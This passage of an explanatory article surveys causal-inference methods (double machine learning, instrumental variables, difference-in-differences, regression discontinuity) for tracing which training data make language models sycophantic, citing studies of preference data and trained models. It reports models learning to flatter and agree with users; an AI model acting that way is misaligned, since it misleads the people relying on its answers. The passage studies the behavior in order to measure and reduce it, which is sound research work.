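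(τ·E[V²] + E[d_e·d_q]) / (E[V²] + E[d_e²])

Here that is (5 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.16 + 0.01), or 5.9 points. Each error affects the result only when multiplied by another error, so small errors change the result very little.

A simpler approach estimates only g, subtracts it from the outcomes and regresses the result on the treatment. The table compares the two methods when regularization pulls every prediction toward the middle.

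| Error in predicted treatment | Error in predicted outcome | Estimate from subtracting g alone | Estimate from regressing residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2 points | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.05 | 1 point | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 points | 5.12 | 5.01 |

Halving the prediction errors halves the bias of the simple method but cuts the bias of DML to about a quarter. In a simulation with random forests, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that the DML estimator was almost unbiased. The simple estimator was badly biased, even though the simulated relationship was smooth and involved few variables, which should have suited the algorithm.

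If the treatment prediction is exactly right, the estimate is correct even when the outcome prediction is badly wrong. In the example, predicting a rate of 22.5% for every model, regardless of size, still gives an estimate of 5 points. An error in the treatment prediction alone shifts the estimate by an amount that depends on the square of the error, and would give 4.7 points in the example.

These guarantees apply to large samples. The theory typically requires both prediction errors to shrink faster than 1/n^¼ as the number of units n grows, so that their product shrinks faster than 1/√n, the rate at which chance error falls. For 250,000 preference pairs, 1/n^¼ is about 0.04 and its square is 0.002. For 100 training runs, they are 0.32 and 0.1, so the product of the errors may still be large enough to matter.

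### Cross-fitting

A flexible algorithm can also memorize the runs it was trained on, including the part of each sycophancy rate that the slice caused. If each predicted outcome in the example moves halfway toward the model's actual rate, the outcome residuals shrink by half and the estimate falls from 5 points to 2.5.

Cross-fitting prevents this by never predicting a run with an algorithm that trained on it. The developer divides the runs into, say, five groups, trains both algorithms on four groups and uses them to predict the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives residuals for all 100 runs, which the developer combines in one regression. Because every run contributes, the estimate loses little precision.

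This works only if the groups are independent. Runs that differ only in their seeds should stay in the same group, because otherwise the algorithm can learn from near-copies of the run it must predict. The result also depends on how the runs are divided, and repeating the analysis with several random divisions shows how much it varies.

The choice of algorithm can matter more. When Ahrens and colleagues reanalyzed the job-market study, reasonable algorithms led to substantively different conclusions about the effect of pay. They recommend comparing several algorithms. A developer with 100 runs, and therefore 80 in each training set, should expect the estimate to depend on the algorithm at least as much.

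### The efficient influence function

A second version of DML drops the assumption that the effect is the same for every run. It needs predictions of the outcome with the slice, μ₁(L), and without it, μ₀(L). Each run then makes the contribution

μ₁(L) − μ₀(L) + A·(Y − μ₁(L))/e(L) − (1 − A)·(Y − μ₀(L))/(1 − e(L))

The average of these contributions estimates the average effect. The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the other two correct it using the prediction errors for runs whose outcome the developer knows. Subtracting the average effect from a run's contribution gives the efficient influence function. "Efficient" means its variance sets the lowest chance error an estimator can reach in large samples without further assumptions.

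The correction makes the estimator doubly robust, meaning it remains right if either the outcome predictions or the propensity scores are right. Suppose both outcome predictions are 22.5% for every model, so the predicted effect is zero. With the correct propensity scores, the 80 models that had the usual treatment for their size contribute 15.6 points each, and the 20 exceptions contribute −37.5 each. The average is still 5 points. If the outcome predictions are right and the propensity scores are wrong, the correction averages zero and the estimate is again 5 points.

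Ahrens and colleagues note that statisticians also use "influence function" for the formulas on which DML relies, so these are easily confused with the influence functions of data attribution. Both kinds go back to Hampel's work in robust statistics, but the one in data attribution predicts how a retrained model would behave, while the one in DML corrects an estimate of an average effect in a population. The −37.5 for a large model without the slice shows that this run counts heavily in the estimate because there are few like it, and does not predict the behavior of any retrained model.

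*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives an efficient influence function for scoring language models from people's choices between the models' answers.

### Doubly robust preference training

Researchers have built similar corrections into preference training itself. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a score and the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Frauen and colleagues point out that real preferences can violate this model. People may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

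*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that converges on the right answer if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. The reference policy gives the original system's probability of producing each response. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) still assumes an underlying score, but does not assume a known formula for turning scores into choices.

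Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, work with single texts and readers' numerical responses to them, such as ratings. Such ratings are often confounded. People who use hate speech are more likely to read it and also more likely to rate it highly, so a model trained on their ratings may learn that it is good. Crowdsourcing platforms avoid this by assigning texts to readers at random. To estimate how readers would respond to the texts that a model f writes, the researchers combine two averages:

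average of [P_f(X)/P_R(X)]·(Y − ĝ(X)) over the randomly assigned texts + average of ĝ(X) over texts written by f

P_R(X) is the probability that the experiment assigned text X, P_f(X) is the probability that the model f writes it, and ĝ predicts the reader's response. Because the researchers know P_R, the estimate is unbiased even if they trained ĝ on confounded ratings. Training then adjusts f to raise the estimate.

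All three methods change how a model learns from preferences, but none estimates which training examples or slices caused a finished model's behavior. A developer could still compare a model trained with a doubly robust method to one trained with DPO to see how much the training objective contributed.

### Training runs as units

Frauen and colleagues propose treating the proportions of a pre-training mixture as continuous treatments. The share of code or books would be A, the data sources and training context would be L, and the finished model's performance would be Y. A model fitted to past runs could then predict the result of an untried mixture. They present this as a research opportunity and do not test it.

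The main obstacle is the small number of runs. Twenty slices require 20 treatment predictions, and a company with 100 runs has only five runs per slice. Mixture proportions also add up to 100%, so increasing the share of code always reduces the share of other data, and the developer must specify which data it replaces.

Company habits make the shortage worse by reducing the variation in treatment. The standard error of the residual regression is the seed noise divided by √Σ(A − e)². For the hundred models, with seed noise of 3 points, this is 3/√16 = 0.75 points. If the company had given the slice to 49 of the 50 large models and one of the 50 small ones, the sum of squares would fall to 1.96 and the standard error would rise to 2.1 points. Without those two exceptions, positivity would fail and every treatment residual would be zero.

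Assigning slices at random removes the bias without DML. Because the propensity score is known, poor outcome predictions cannot bias the DML estimate, and good ones can make it more precise. Suppose the company tosses a coin to decide whether each of 50 large and 50 small models is trained on the slice. Without the slice, the rate is 30% for large models and 10% for small ones. A plain comparison has a standard error of about 2.1 points, mostly because chance may put more large models in one group. Predicting the rate from model size reduces the standard error to 0.6 points. Reaching that precision without the predictions would take 12 times as many runs.

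The gain comes entirely from differences that the developer can predict. Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of model on random subsets of data. In an experiment like theirs, most of the variation unrelated to the data is noise from the random seed, which the developer can't predict from any record of the run.

Each run may also use a dataset that no other run shares, which leaves no runs with the same treatment to compare. Dhawan, Paruthi and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Supervised Learning Objectives for High-Dimensional Treatment Effects*, where the treatments are texts that people read. The usual weighting methods average the outcomes of units that received exactly the same text, which fails when each text occurs only once. The researchers instead fine-tuned a language model to predict the average outcome from the text, using weights that balance the confounders between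 texts.

In a partly simulated test with 10,000 Amazon reviews, the predictions generalized to reviews the model had not seen. Averaging them over reviews with a given property also estimated the effect of sentiment or length at least as well as estimators built separately for each property. The approach assumes no hidden confounding and requires similar texts to have similar effects. If the treatments were changes to training data, 10,000 of them would require 10,000 training runs. The sparse datamodels needed about as many, even though they used random subsets and so had no confounding to remove.

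No published study seems to have applied DML to training data attribution and checked its estimates by retraining. The nearest work, *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), uses prompts as treatments and estimates which ones improve a model's answers. In past records, a prompt may look good only because people used it on easy questions. The study represented prompts and questions as vectors and used DML to separate the prompt's effect from the question's difficulty. Its estimates ranked new prompts more accurately than an ordinary predictive model did. Using that model's predictions instead of the DML estimates led to worse prompt choices, especially on hard questions.

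This application works because a developer can give one model thousands of prompts at little expense, and one prompt does not change the model's answer to the next. Each answer is therefore a separate unit with its own treatment, unlike when the treatment is a slice of training data.

### Preference pairs as units

Preference datasets contain enough pairs for DML. The outcome is the annotator's choice, and the treatment is a feature on which the two responses differ, such as how much each validates the user. The other features are confounders. DML then estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being chosen when everything else stays the same. Studies of preference data have so far mostly addressed this question with ordinary regressions.

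Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early and influential one. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice:

P(first response preferred) = σ(Σ_i α_i·φ_i)

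Here φ_i is 1 if the first response has more of feature i, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is the feature's weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Individual features changed the probability that a response was chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though annotators also favored truthful responses.

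The regression used a prior that pulls the weights toward zero, much as LASSO does. If the prior shrinks the weight on friendliness too far, for example, part of the effect of friendliness can be attributed to agreement, because the two often occur together. DML would reduce this bias by predicting both the choice and the degree of agreement from all the other features, but it could not adjust for features that nobody had recorded.

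Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, discover features from the data rather than choosing them in advance, as Sharma and colleagues did. They convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into recognizable parts, finds 32 features in each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a logistic regression estimates its effect on which response is chosen, controlling for length.

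Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Their effects differed between datasets. On LMArena, where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, refusing a request reduced the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while annotators for hh-rlhf preferred responses that deflected unethical requests. Mixing datasets can therefore give a model conflicting training signals.

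Such an effect can easily mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability was estimated to reduce a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Relevance probably confounded the estimate, and controlling for length did not correct for it.

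*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that, in general, a choice alone rarely reveals the reason for it, because two options may differ in thousands of ways. A student who picks Brown over Penn State probably likes small classes, but the choice also fits a preference for names early in the alphabet. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, limiting a preference model to a few dimensions that a language model had named as plausible reasons improved predictions of new choices. Letting participants correct the inferred reasons improved the predictions further.

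### From annotators' choices to the model's behavior

Even with a perfect estimate of what annotators reward, a developer would not know what the model learned. Suppose annotators care only about length, and validating responses tend to be longer. DML would correctly estimate that validation has no effect on their choices. But the chosen responses would still be more validating on average, and DPO trains the model to make those responses more probable. The model could therefore become more validating as well as more verbose. Movva and colleagues also note that a model can learn a feature that did not cause annotators' choices.

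For this purpose, the adjustment that makes DML attractive may remove part of what the developer is looking for. The unadjusted difference between chosen and rejected responses can better predict what a model will learn. This difference is also defined for the OLMo pairs that a fixed rule labeled.

To test how labels affect training, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the preference against refusals, then trained a reward model on the resulting data. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely changed. The experiment shows an effect on a reward model, which grades responses, but does not measure how an assistant trained with that reward model would behave.

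Sharma and colleagues had earlier studied the next step. They used the preference model behind Claude 2, which had been trained partly on the data they analyzed, to pick the best of up to 32 responses. Choosing from more responses reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, two kinds increased, including one that selection had reduced. Much of the sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. The annotators' preference for agreement therefore did not reliably predict even whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

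In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared the data directly with the trained model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the post-training data released with OLMo 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to measure features of the chosen and rejected responses. For each group of similar features, they calculated how much more often it appeared in chosen responses, relative to the rest of the dataset. They used this as a prediction of how the model's responses would change between SFT and DPO, and compared it with the actual change.

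The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes when the researchers started from response features and looked for the data that rewarded them, and 58% when they started from particular kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also identified pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did become less resistant to such requests after DPO.

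These correlations are strong for a method that makes no causal adjustment. However, they were measured across many features in one trained model, and no training run left out the relevant pairs. A feature might increase because the data reward it, or because it tends to accompany another feature that the data reward.

This problem arose in practice when the researchers tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text or emoji, and most methods changed the other habits too. They also removed preference pairs that seemed to teach the model to write objectionable fan fiction, but DPO still tended to increase the behavior. The SFT data contained a much larger group of similar examples, and the researchers suggest that other preference pairs may have strengthened what the model had already learned from them.

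Sycophancy was even harder to trace. Bhalla and colleagues found a group of pairs that reward agreement with speculative claims about physics, but little else in Dolci that was clearly sycophantic. On general tests, their model was already highly sycophantic after SFT, and DPO changed this only slightly. Penalizing sycophancy more heavily during DPO only brought the rate back to about its SFT level, so most of the behavior came from earlier training, and an analysis of the preference pairs cannot trace it there.

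## Natural experiments: instruments, training order and cut-offs

Matching and double machine learning can adjust only for confounders that someone recorded. In a natural experiment, researchers use something that changed the treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so they do not have to identify the confounders. For training data, this might be a lottery, the random order of the examples, or an arbitrary cut-off that admits one item and excludes a nearly identical one.

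### Instrumental variables

During the Vietnam War, a lottery over birth dates helped decide which young American men the army drafted. Economists later used it to estimate how military service affected earnings. Men who served differed from other men in many unrecorded ways, but men with low lottery numbers were on average just like men with high ones. The lottery number is an instrumental variable, or instrument, because it changes the chance of treatment (military service) and has no other connection with the outcome (earnings).

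Suppose a company trained 64 models and, before each run, randomly chose which of two pools of annotators would label the preference pairs. A pair is "agreeing" if its chosen response agrees with the user more than its rejected response does. Annotators in the second pool like agreement more than those in the first do.

| | First pool | Second pool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agreeing pairs | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
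| Sycophancy rate | 14% | 16% | 2 points |

The estimator divides the change in the outcome by the change in the treatment:

effect = [E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0)] / [E(A | Z = 1) − E(A | Z = 0)]

Here Z is 1 for the second pool and 0 for the first, A is the share of agreeing pairs, and Y is the sycophancy rate. The result is 2/10 = 0.2, so each additional 10 points of agreeing pairs adds 2 points to the sycophancy rate. If the sycophancy rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs with the same share of agreeing pairs, the standard error on the 2-point increase is 0.5 points.

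Directly comparing runs that have many agreeing pairs with runs that have few could give a different answer, because some teams may have removed agreeing pairs after the labeling and their other choices, such as the SFT data, may have differed. The ratio uses only the differences that the lottery caused in the share of agreeing pairs, so these choices do not bias it.

An instrument must be relevant, meaning that it changes the treatment, which the company can check in its records. It must also satisfy exclusion, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the treatment. The lottery does not guarantee exclusion. If the second pool also prefers confident answers, and confidence by itself adds 1 point to the sycophancy rate, agreeing pairs account for only half of the 2-point difference. Weak instruments increase the error because the ratio divides the direct effect by the change in treatment.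 If the second pool had raised the share of agreeing pairs by only 2 points, the same 1-point direct effect would add 5 points to the estimated effect of a 10-point increase.

### Whose effect the ratio measures

Some men would have joined the army whatever their lottery number, and others would have avoided service regardless, so the draft lottery gives no information about the effect of service on either group. The same limit applies when a company draws lots to decide which teams receive a recommendation to use the validating slice. Suppose 70% of the teams that receive the recommendation use the slice, compared with 30% of the others. If the recommendation never puts a team off using the slice, then 30% of teams would always use it, 30% never would, and 40% would use it only if they received the recommendation.

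Statisticians call this last group compliers. If the average sycophancy rate is 2 points higher among runs with the recommendation, the whole difference comes from the compliers. The slice therefore raises the rate in their runs by 2/0.4 = 5 points. The company cannot tell which teams are compliers, because it sees what each team does with the recommendation or without it, but never both.

Monotonicity is the assumption that no team does the opposite of what the company recommends. Without it, the ratio can be badly wrong. Suppose the slice adds 4 points to sycophancy for the half of teams that are compliers, and 20 points for the tenth that do the opposite of the recommendation. The recommendation raises average sycophancy by 0.5 × 4 = 2 points through the first group and lowers it by 0.1 × 20 = 2 points through the second. The estimate is therefore zero, even though the slice raises sycophancy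 in every run that uses it.

In the annotator example, monotonicity means that the second pool never produces fewer agreeing pairs for a run than the first pool would have. The ratio is then a weighted average of the effects across runs, with more weight on runs whose share of agreeing pairs changes more. The lottery changed that share mostly within the range of 20% to 30%, so the ratio may not predict the effect of a dataset in which 60% of the pairs are agreeing.

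Instruments also require more runs than direct randomization. When the recommendation changes the treatment in 40% of runs, the company needs about six times as many runs (1/0.4²) for the same precision. A company that can organize a lottery should therefore randomize the slice itself. An instrument is more useful when the lottery has already taken place for another reason.

With recorded confounders or several instruments, researchers usually replace the ratio with two-stage least squares. A first regression predicts the treatment from the instrument, and a second regresses the outcome on the predicted treatment. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) uses this method to test whether retrievers, which rank documents for a search query, give higher scores to documents with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. The instrument is whether a person or a language model wrote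 the document. A language model can rewrite any human document while keeping its meaning, so the researchers assumed that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. But a rewrite may also be clearer or better organized, which would violate exclusion. The treatment is a property of the documents that a finished retriever ranks, so the estimate does not concern training data.

### Candidate instruments in the training process

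A training pipeline contains many random or nearly random events. The table lists three that might change the share of agreeing pairs.

| Candidate instrument | How it changes the share | How exclusion could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of annotators | Some annotators choose agreeing responses more often | They may also prefer longer, warmer or more confident responses |
| Sampling seed | Some runs draw more agreeing pairs by chance | The same seed may set the order of the data |
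| Random filter errors | A fault admits agreeing pairs that the filter would have removed | The fault also admits anything else that the filter removes |

Annotator assignment is the most promising of these because companies may already distribute work at random and record who labeled what. The company could adjust for differences in the length of the chosen responses, but not for a preference that nobody measured. Comparing several pools of annotators provides a partial check. If one pair of pools gives an effect of 2 points for every 10-point increase in agreeing pairs and another gives 6, either the exclusion assumption fails or the two pairs change the data in different runs, which respond differently. Similar estimates would be reassuring, although all the pools could share the same unwanted preference.

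The random assignment must also be across training runs. Randomly assigning annotators to individual pairs within one dataset produces thousands of randomized labels but only one trained model.

Sampling seeds come closest to satisfying exclusion if the company uses separate seeds for choosing the data and for the rest of training, but their relevance is weak because they barely change the share of agreeing pairs. If each run draws 260,000 pairs from a much larger collection in which 20% are agreeing, the share varies between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.08 points. At 0.2 points of sycophancy per point of share, a typical draw would change the sycophancy rate by 0.016 points. With seed noise of 2 points, the effect would reach two standard errors only after about 65,000 runs. Random retraining avoids this problem by including or excluding whole slices, which changes the data much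 more. Even with enough runs, the estimate from sampling seeds would include the effects of any other features that agreeing pairs tend to have.

Filter errors are rarely random. A classifier meant to remove flattering responses may miss sarcastic or unusually worded ones, so the pairs it lets through by mistake differ from those it removes. A computer failure that disables the filter for some runs is closer to random assignment. But the failure would change everything the filter controls, so the company could estimate the effect of switching off the filter more reliably than the effect of the agreeing pairs alone.

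Instruments have also appeared in work on alignment, which aims to make a model behave as people want. According to Frauen and colleagues, Xia and colleagues proposed in 2024 using an instrumental-variable framework to remove confounding biases during alignment. The method is meant to train a less biased model and does not estimate how much a particular slice of data changed a finished model's behavior.

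### An instrument for pirated books

One study, *Cloze Encounters*, does use an instrument for data attribution. Jia and Nagaraj (2025) estimated how Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books, affected commercial language models. They tested 12,916 books, 6,349 of them in Books3. For each book, they took about 100 short passages, hid one name in each and had six models guess the name. Directly comparing books in Books3 with the others would be misleading because popular books may be more likely to appear both in Books3 and elsewhere in the training data.

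For each book, their instrument was the share of Books3 published in the same year. The compiler, Shawn Presser, took the books from an online library of pirated texts that covered some years much better than others, and 2013 and 2014 supplied almost 14% of the collection. The instrument is clearly relevant, since in the first-stage regression a book from a year with 7% of the collection was about 46 percentage points more likely to be in Books3 than an equally popular book from a year with 1%.

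The estimates suggest that including a book in Books3 raised the share of correct guesses by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 points for GPT-4o, or 23% and 21% relative to each model's average accuracy. The relative increases were between 7% and 9% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed no detectable effect. The effect was larger for less popular books, perhaps because the models had fewer summaries and quotations to learn from.

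Jia and Nagaraj argue that once they control for popularity and ratings, publication year should matter only through Books3. This may not hold, because a book published after a developer finished collecting data would be missing from every source, and Books3 also contains few recent books. Publication year may also affect how much people write about a book online, which reader ratings may not fully capture. Most of the companies do not disclose their training data, so a model may have learned the books from another collection with similar coverage. The estimate would then describe the effect of pirated books more generally.

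The law professor Matthew Sag makes a different objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*. Guessing a hidden name tests memorization, and earlier researchers had used it for that purpose. Sag argues that even if exclusion holds, the estimate is still the effect of Books3 on a name-guessing score, from which we can learn little about how well a model reasons, summarizes or follows instructions. The objection matters for sycophancy too. An instrument that changes which texts a model saw can provide evidence about those texts, but it cannot detect an effect that Books3 had on the model's answers about all books, because that effect cancels when we compare books within one model.

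### Difference-in-differences

Random training order is another source of evidence. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, so it is random which texts a model has trained on by a given checkpoint. If the developers saved enough checkpoints, researchers can track the model's predictions of a text before and after it trains on that text.

A before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect, because a model in training gets better at predicting almost everything. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the improvement on text that the model did not train on. The outcome in this invented example is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text.

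| Text | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on between the checkpoints | −310 | −300 | 10 |
| Held out | −290 | −284 | 6 |
| Difference in gains | | | 4 |

The estimated effect is 10 − 6 = 4. This is a difference in logarithms, so training on the text made it about 55 times more probable than it would otherwise have been. Comparing only the final values would give −300 − (−284) = −16, wrongly suggesting that training on a text makes a model worse at predicting it. The held-out text was easier to predict from the start, and subtracting each text's starting value removes that difference.

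The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the first text, that text would have gained as much as the held-out text. If the first text were a kind of writing that the model was learning especially fast, such as computer code early in training, some of the 4 points would reflect faster learning of that kind of writing in general. The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Duplicates can violate this assumption, because a model that has already trained on a copy has learned part of the text before the first measurement.

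### Memorization profiles

In 2024, Lesci and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the log-likelihood of 16,300 sequences of about 2,000 tokens each, including 2,000 held-out sequences, at 96 checkpoints. Because the developers had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, Lesci and colleagues treated all the sequences that a model trained on between two checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 of the about one million sequences in each group.

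Random order would justify subtracting the log-likelihood of held-out text from that of training text, but the developers had removed duplicates only from the training data, so the two sets differed. Difference-in-differences allows for such differences as long as the trends are parallel, and under mild conditions it is also more precise. To reduce the risk from duplicates, the researchers used the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated data and analyzed only the first pass through that data.

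The estimates form a grid called a memorization profile, with one row for each group of training text and one column for each checkpoint. Each row shows how strongly the model memorized a group when it trained on it and how much of that effect remained at later checkpoints. Each entry is an average over a group, because estimating the effect on a single sequence would require stronger assumptions.

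Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The smallest model had no detectable memorization of a text beyond the first checkpoint after training on it. In the models that retained some memorization, the effect stopped declining after about 25,000 steps. Memorization profiles from a 410-million-parameter model predicted those of the 12-billion-parameter model well.

The immediate effect was stronger early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate, but by the end of the first pass the models had forgotten many of the early groups and remembered the last ones best. The researchers suggest that the model learns more about the current text from large steps, but that these also overwrite what it learned before, while the small steps at the end overwrite less. They recommend putting text that a model should learn from but not memorize near the beginning of training.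 This explanation is plausible, but all the models followed the same kind of learning-rate schedule, so the study could not separate the effect of a text's position from that of the learning rate.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measures the effect of a single exposure more directly. The researchers inserted documents into the training of OLMo 2 and held out a partner for each one. Among 4,832 pairs whose documents the model had verifiably not seen before, training on a document once raised its log-likelihood relative to its partner by an average of 0.0221 per token (standard error 0.0004), making each token about 2% more probable. But the inserted document gained more than its partner in only 85% of the pairs, so a single pair is much weaker evidence than the average.

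### From a text's effect on itself to other behavior

Both studies estimate how training on a text changes the model's prediction of that same text, so their methods could not show which preference pairs make a model give in to users. Even for simple facts, training text does not reliably determine behavior. Nadkarni and colleagues found that adding relevant documents does not guarantee that a model learns a fact, and removing them does not always prevent it.

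In *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) also studied how training order affects predictions of other text. They trained a model once and saved a checkpoint after every batch. At each checkpoint, they calculated the update that every batch would have caused and how that update would change if the parameters were slightly different. They could then estimate, one batch at a time, how the parameters would change under a new order without running the training. For comparing many orders, this is up to 133 times faster than retraining for each one.

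The researchers checked the estimates by retraining a 636-million-parameter model in ten random orders, with the data divided into 8 to 256 batches. The error in predicted perplexity was 20% to 56% smaller than that of random guesses within the range of the true results, which makes the estimates useful but far from exact. A second version with a more detailed approximation was usually more accurate.

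With eight batches, both the estimates and actual retraining showed that the model remembered later batches better, much as in the Pythia models. Batches similar to the test text also improved predictions of that text more when they came later, so order can affect more than memorization of the batch itself. The position of dissimilar batches had little or no consistent effect. The outcome was prediction error, and nobody has shown that the method works for a behavior such as giving in to a user.

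The random order of a single preference-training run probably varies too little to reveal which pairs made OLMo sycophantic. The developer could save a checkpoint after every 10,000 pairs and test whether the sycophancy rate rises faster over intervals that happen to contain more of the validating slice. With 60,000 validating pairs among 260,000, each interval would contain about 2,300 of them, give or take 40. If the whole slice adds 20 percentage points to the rate, 40 extra pairs would add about 0.013 points. Even with 11,000 answers per checkpoint, the error in measuring the rate is at least 0.4 points, which is too large to detect that difference.

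Concentrating the slice in a few randomly chosen intervals would produce larger differences, but the intervals would not be independent units, because the model would carry what it learned in each one into the next. Comparing one run before and after a stage provides no control group, so a difference-in-differences estimate requires a second run that starts from the same checkpoint and continues without the slice.

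### Regression discontinuity at the edge of a vocabulary

Regression discontinuity uses a cut-off as a natural experiment when items just above and just below it are nearly alike. If a school gives scholarships to everyone who scores at least 80 on a test, pupils who score 79 and 80 probably have similar abilities, but only those with 80 receive the money. A jump in later results at the cut-off is evidence of the scholarship's effect.

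*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study tokenizers, which divide text into the pieces, or subwords, that a language model processes. A tokenizer might represent "hello" as one subword or as "he" followed by "llo". A perfect model would assign the word the same probability either way. The researchers call the difference that arises in real models "tokenization bias".

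Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, begins with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighboring pair into a new subword. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a preset size, such as 32,000. Continuing past that point produces the subwords that would have come next. Subwords just inside the vocabulary are about as frequent as those just outside, although both differ greatly from the first ones added.

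The researchers fitted a regression to 5,000 subwords around the cut-off:

Y = a + b·(rank − K) + ψ·W + error

Here Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to a subword's characters, rank is the subword's place on the list, K is the vocabulary size, and W is 1 if the vocabulary includes the subword and 0 otherwise. The slope b captures the gradual change from frequent to rarer subwords, so ψ measures only the jump at the cut-off. The key assumption is continuity, meaning that average outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cut-off if the treatment had not changed there.

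In a model with 57 million parameters, the log-probability of a subword's characters was −7.72 just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 just outside. The difference of 2.88 means that being in the vocabulary made the characters roughly 17 times more probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. In the smaller model, the effect fell sharply at the start of training and then slowly grew.

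A narrow window around the cut-off compares very similar subwords but contains few of them, while a wide one depends more on estimating the slope correctly. The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 subwords and stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Fitting more flexible curves gave similar results to fitting a straight line. The estimate strictly applies only to subwords near the cut-off, although the nearly flat trend on either side suggests that it may hold somewhat further away.

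### Cut-offs in data filters

Developers also use cut-offs to choose training data, and some of their filters might support the same design, though researchers do not appear to have published such a study. Judging by the tokenizer example, the filter would have to give each item a fine-grained score, the developer would have to set the threshold without looking at the outcome, and someone would have to keep the rejected items and their scores. Nothing else that affects the outcome could change at the threshold.

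| Filter | Suitability |
|---|---|
| Quality score between 0 and 1 for web pages | Good, if many pages lie close to the threshold |
| Removal of pages that are too similar to another page | Poor, because the model still trains on a near-copy of the removed page |
| Preference pairs kept only if a judge scores the responses at least 2 points apart | Poor with whole-number scores, because no pair lies just below 2 |
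| Date on which the developer stopped collecting text | Possible, but the data may already contain fewer pages from the last months |

A quality filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let researchers compare the model's predictions of pages that scored 0.499 and 0.501. Pages vary widely in how predictable they are. If the standard deviation were 0.5 per token, researchers would need about 5,000 pages on each side of the threshold to reduce the standard error of a simple difference to 0.01, less than half the effect of one exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment. They would need far fewer pages if they measured each page's gain since an earlier checkpoint. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the differences in gain varied so little that about ten pairs would have given the same precision.

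Passing some filters only raises a page's probability of inclusion, because the page must also pass other tests. Suppose that crossing the threshold raises this probability from 10% to 60% and the average log-probability per token by 0.01. Dividing the increase in log-probability by the increase in inclusion gives an effect of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. This is again the instrumental-variables ratio, with the threshold as the instrument. It applies to pages whose inclusion depended on passing this test.

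The result would still concern only borderline pages and the model's predictions of those pages. A toxicity filter might prevent much harm by removing extremely toxic text, even if pages near the threshold have no effect. Any effect on the model's general behavior would again cancel out.

To study sycophancy with this design, a developer would need a cut-off that applies to whole training runs. The developer might, for example, use the validating slice only when a small pilot model scores at least 70 on a helpfulness test. Runs whose pilots scored 69 and 71 would then be comparable. With seed noise of 2 points, 16 randomized runs give a standard error of 1 point. The cut-off design needs about 64 runs for the same precision, all with pilot scores near 70, because the developer must also estimate the slope around the cut-off.

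## Comparing checkpoints before and after each training stage

A developer with a single training run can still make one comparison at full scale. If the developer saved the model before and after preference training, the difference between the two checkpoints is the effect of that stage:

effect of stage s = m(θ_s) − m(θ_(s−1))

Here θ_s is the model's parameters at the end of stage s, and m is the behavior metric. A saved model does not change without further training, so the earlier checkpoint shows exactly what would have happened if training had stopped there. Medical researchers need a control group because patients may recover or get worse without the drug. As long as both checkpoints are evaluated on the same test, no confounder can bias the comparison.

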